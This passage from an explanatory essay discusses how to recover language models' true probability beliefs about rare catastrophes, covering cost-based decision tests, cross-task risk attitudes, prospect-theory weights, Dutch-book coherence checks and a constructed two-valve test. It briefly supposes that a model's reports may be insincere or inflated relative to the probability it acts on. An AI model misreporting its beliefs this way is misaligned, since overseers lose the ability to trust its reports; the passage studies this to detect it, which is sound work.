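| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |

The estimated weights for each kind of error had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. Still, the models described their own priorities poorly, and typically exaggerated how much more weight they gave to a missed disease than to a false diagnosis.

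When the prompt specified the costs, the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. The costs estimated from those decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 went the wrong way most often. These errors could badly mislead someone who infers a model's beliefs from its switch points. For example, if a prompt says that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should act when it believes the probability is above 1%. If it acts as if a miss were only 5 times as bad, it will act only above about 17%. A model that believes the probability is 2% will then do nothing, and will appear to believe it is less than 1%.

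Giving a model new information can also change its apparent preferences. Including the true probability in the prompt made models less willing to defer, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. Predictions of how much supplying the probability would help had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit when they assumed fixed preferences, and 0.75 when they allowed preferences to shift.

The researchers also tried stating a cost function when they asked for the probability. This hardly changed the estimated costs, but the reports did better on the two checks from their earlier paper when the question didn't include a cost function. That is a reason to leave consequences out of the question when the aim is to learn a probability.

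This method of estimating how bad a model considers each outcome treats its reported probabilities as its beliefs, so a distorted report distorts the estimate. Suppose a model is undecided about replacing a valve that it believes has a 0.1% chance of failing. It must consider a failure 999 times as bad as an unnecessary replacement. If it reports a 2% chance, the researchers will infer that it considers a failure only 49 times as bad. The team showed that random errors of about 10% in the reports barely affected its estimates, but a consistent twentyfold error in the odds would make the estimates wrong by the same factor.

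### Do models have stable attitudes to risk?

If a model had the same attitude to risk in every context, researchers could measure that attitude once and correct for it in questions about catastrophes. The evidence on whether models are this consistent is mixed.

The best evidence that models have stable attitudes to risk comes from Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. Six models flew a simulated drone, assigned priorities to emergency patients and invested money. In each task they rated the danger and then chose how cautiously to act. Five of the models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The researchers obtained perfect agreement by leaving out Grok 4. They also measured boldness relative to each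 model's own danger rating, so a model that exaggerated danger and then acted sensibly would look bold.

Attitudes to risk seem less stable when the kind of question changes. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and kept the 29 whose answers were competent and consistent enough. Personality surveys, which asked about activities such as skydiving, predicted how risky a model's advice was when people described real dilemmas, but choices between lotteries did not. Claude Opus 5, for example, rated itself fairly likely to go whitewater rafting. But when the choice was between $30,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average, it advised taking the $30,000, while Grok 4.20 chose the gamble.

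The 1% chance in that lottery is closer to the probabilities of rare catastrophes than those used in most of this research. If Claude Opus 5 overweighted that chance, its risk aversion more than offset the effect. But one choice cannot measure overweighting and risk aversion separately, just as bets on a single horse to win could not. With prizes of $10, many models simply picked the option with the higher average payoff, and Fish and colleagues needed stakes of at least $1,000 to see differences.

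*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on simple gambles and found a large difference between reasoning and conversational models. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes its average payoff. For conversational models the correlation was below 0.5, and their choices changed with the order of the options, whether the prompt described gains or losses, and whether it asked for an explanation. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference. Both types moved further from maximizing the average when they saw a list of past payoffs instead of stated odds. The lists had 20 or 100 entries, and an outcome with a 0.1% chance would be missing from about 90% of the 100-entry lists.

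Estimates of probability weighting vary even more. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Tversky–Kahneman formula to seven models' lottery choices. In this formula, a γ below 1 inflates small probabilities and a γ above 1 shrinks them. The theory described two models' choices too poorly for their estimates to mean much. The table shows how the fitted formula weights a 0.1% chance for the other five, with a human estimate for comparison.

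| | γ | Weight given to a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.577 | 1.8% |
| People | 0.685 | 0.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.814 | 0.36% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.867 | 0.25% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.888 | Practically zero |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.645 | Practically zero |

The weights are extrapolations, so none of them is reliable on its own. But they show that language models have no typical weighting curve. The estimates for the same model also changed when Wang and colleagues replaced numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly unlikely".

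These findings can be reconciled. A model can be more willing to take risks than other models across several tasks, even if the exact degree of that willingness changes with the wording. Correcting a reported probability requires the exact degree, so knowing that a model is the second most cautious of six isn't enough to determine whether its 2% should be 0.1% or 1%.

### Betting against a model's probabilities

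Another kind of test checks only whether a model's reports contradict each other. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities contradict each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock and calculated the largest profit that someone betting at the models' probabilities could guarantee.

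In one case, a model gave a 40% probability to a return in one range, 38.33% to a return in the next range, and 81.67% to a return in either. The first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone could buy the two separate bets, sell the combined one, and keep 3.34 cents per dollar of payout, or 1.1 cents for each dollar staked across the three bets.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied much less, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Questions that linked two stocks or several days led to more contradictions. So did irrelevant remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one prompt, nearly all of its contradictions disappeared.

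This test needs neither outcomes nor assumptions about preferences, so it works for events decades away. Andrews and Sarkar demonstrated this with single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead. But coherent reports can still be wrong or insincere. A model that gives 2% to a catastrophe and 98% to its absence is coherent even if it acts as if the probability were 0.1%.

The test can catch compression if the questions divide an event into parts. Suppose a model believes that a disaster has a 0.1% chance, split equally among ten causes that cannot occur together. With a slope of 0.56, it reports about 2% for the disaster and 0.57% for each cause, which add up to 5.7%. If it instead multiplied all its odds by 20, it would report 0.2% for each cause, and the total would match the roughly 2% it reports for the disaster. The guaranteed profit from the compressed reports is only a third of a cent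 per dollar staked. Researchers who average this profit over many questions could easily overlook it, so for rare events they should compare ratios.

### A constructed test for the running example

The following design is an illustration, and its numbers are calculations rather than experimental results. It combines stated costs with a comparison between single and joint events. It extends the earlier test, which described the same valve at an empty site and near a city, where its failure would release poison gas.

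Suppose the valve's true chance of failing within a year is 0.1%. For each site, the model states the probability of failure and, in separate conversations, decides whether to replace the valve at each of the four cost ratios above. The costs, in points, are the same at both sites, and the prompt says that only points count.

If the stated probability rises from 0.1% to 2% near the city but the decisions stay the same, severity affects the probability the model states but not the one it acts on. If both change, the model may believe that the valve is more likely to fail near the city, or it may be adding its own concern for the residents to the stated points. This is the problem of rewards that change value with the event, and more questions about the same valve would not solve it.

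If the model says 2% in both places, the next step is to ask it about two valves. In one version, the gas escapes if valve A fails; in another, if valve B fails; and in a third, only if both fail in the same year. The consequence is the same in all three. If failures are independent, the true chance that both valves fail is 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million.

| Account of the 2% | Valve A | Valve B | Both valves | Sum of ten separate causes of one failure |
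|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 2% |
| Believes 0.1% and compresses log-odds | 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 5.7% |
| Believes 0.1% and multiplies odds by 20 | 2% | 2% | 0.002% | 2% |

Compression multiplies log-odds by a constant, and for small probabilities the log-odds of the joint event are roughly the sum of the two separate log-odds. The compressed report for the joint event is therefore close to the product of the two separate reports, 2% × 2% = 0.04%. A fixed twentyfold inflation applies only once to the joint event, raising its probability from 1 in a million to 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Both accounts predict the same report for each valve, but their predictions for the pair differ by a factor of about 20.

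A sincere belief in 2% and compression each give 0.04% for both valves, so the joint question cannot distinguish them. The last column can, because only compression, among these explanations, makes the separate causes add up to much more than the whole. However, listing the causes might also raise their total by drawing the model's attention to dangers it would otherwise have overlooked. The joint question also cannot distinguish a fear of missing disasters from the risk aversion of a forecaster paid by the Brier score, since both multiply small odds by a nearly constant factor.

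The predictions for the pair depend on three assumptions. First, the model must believe that the failures are independent. If it believes that 5% of failures come from a power cut that disables both valves, its probability for the pair rises from one in a million to about 50 in a million, and a twentyfold inflation produces a report of 0.1%, which is higher than the prediction for compression. Second, the inflation must be the same for the pair as for each valve. A model that treated a double failure as 400 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 20 times, would report 0.04%. Third, compression must pull toward 50%. If it pulls toward 10% with a slope of 0.36, the report for each valve is still 2%, but the report for the pair is 0.17%.

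The model must also estimate the probability of the joint event directly. If it estimates 2% for each valve and multiplies, its answer will be 0.04% whatever caused the 2%. The racetrack test with compound bets similarly depended on whether bettors judged a combination in steps. Reasoning models are likely to multiply because the question looks like a textbook exercise. The researcher could describe the pair as one piece of equipment with its own maintenance record, but the model would then have to estimate a one-in-a-million chance from evidence instead of calculating it. The answer format must also allow numbers that small.

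Decisions about the pair could provide a further check. If a miss loses 49,999 points and a false alarm loses 1, the model should act when the probability is above 0.002%. It should therefore act if it believes the probability is 2% for each valve, which gives 0.04% for the pair, but not if it believes 0.1%, which gives 0.0001%. But this requires the model to weigh penalties that differ by a factor of about 50,000, and the models in the medical tasks often failed to apply the penalties they were given.
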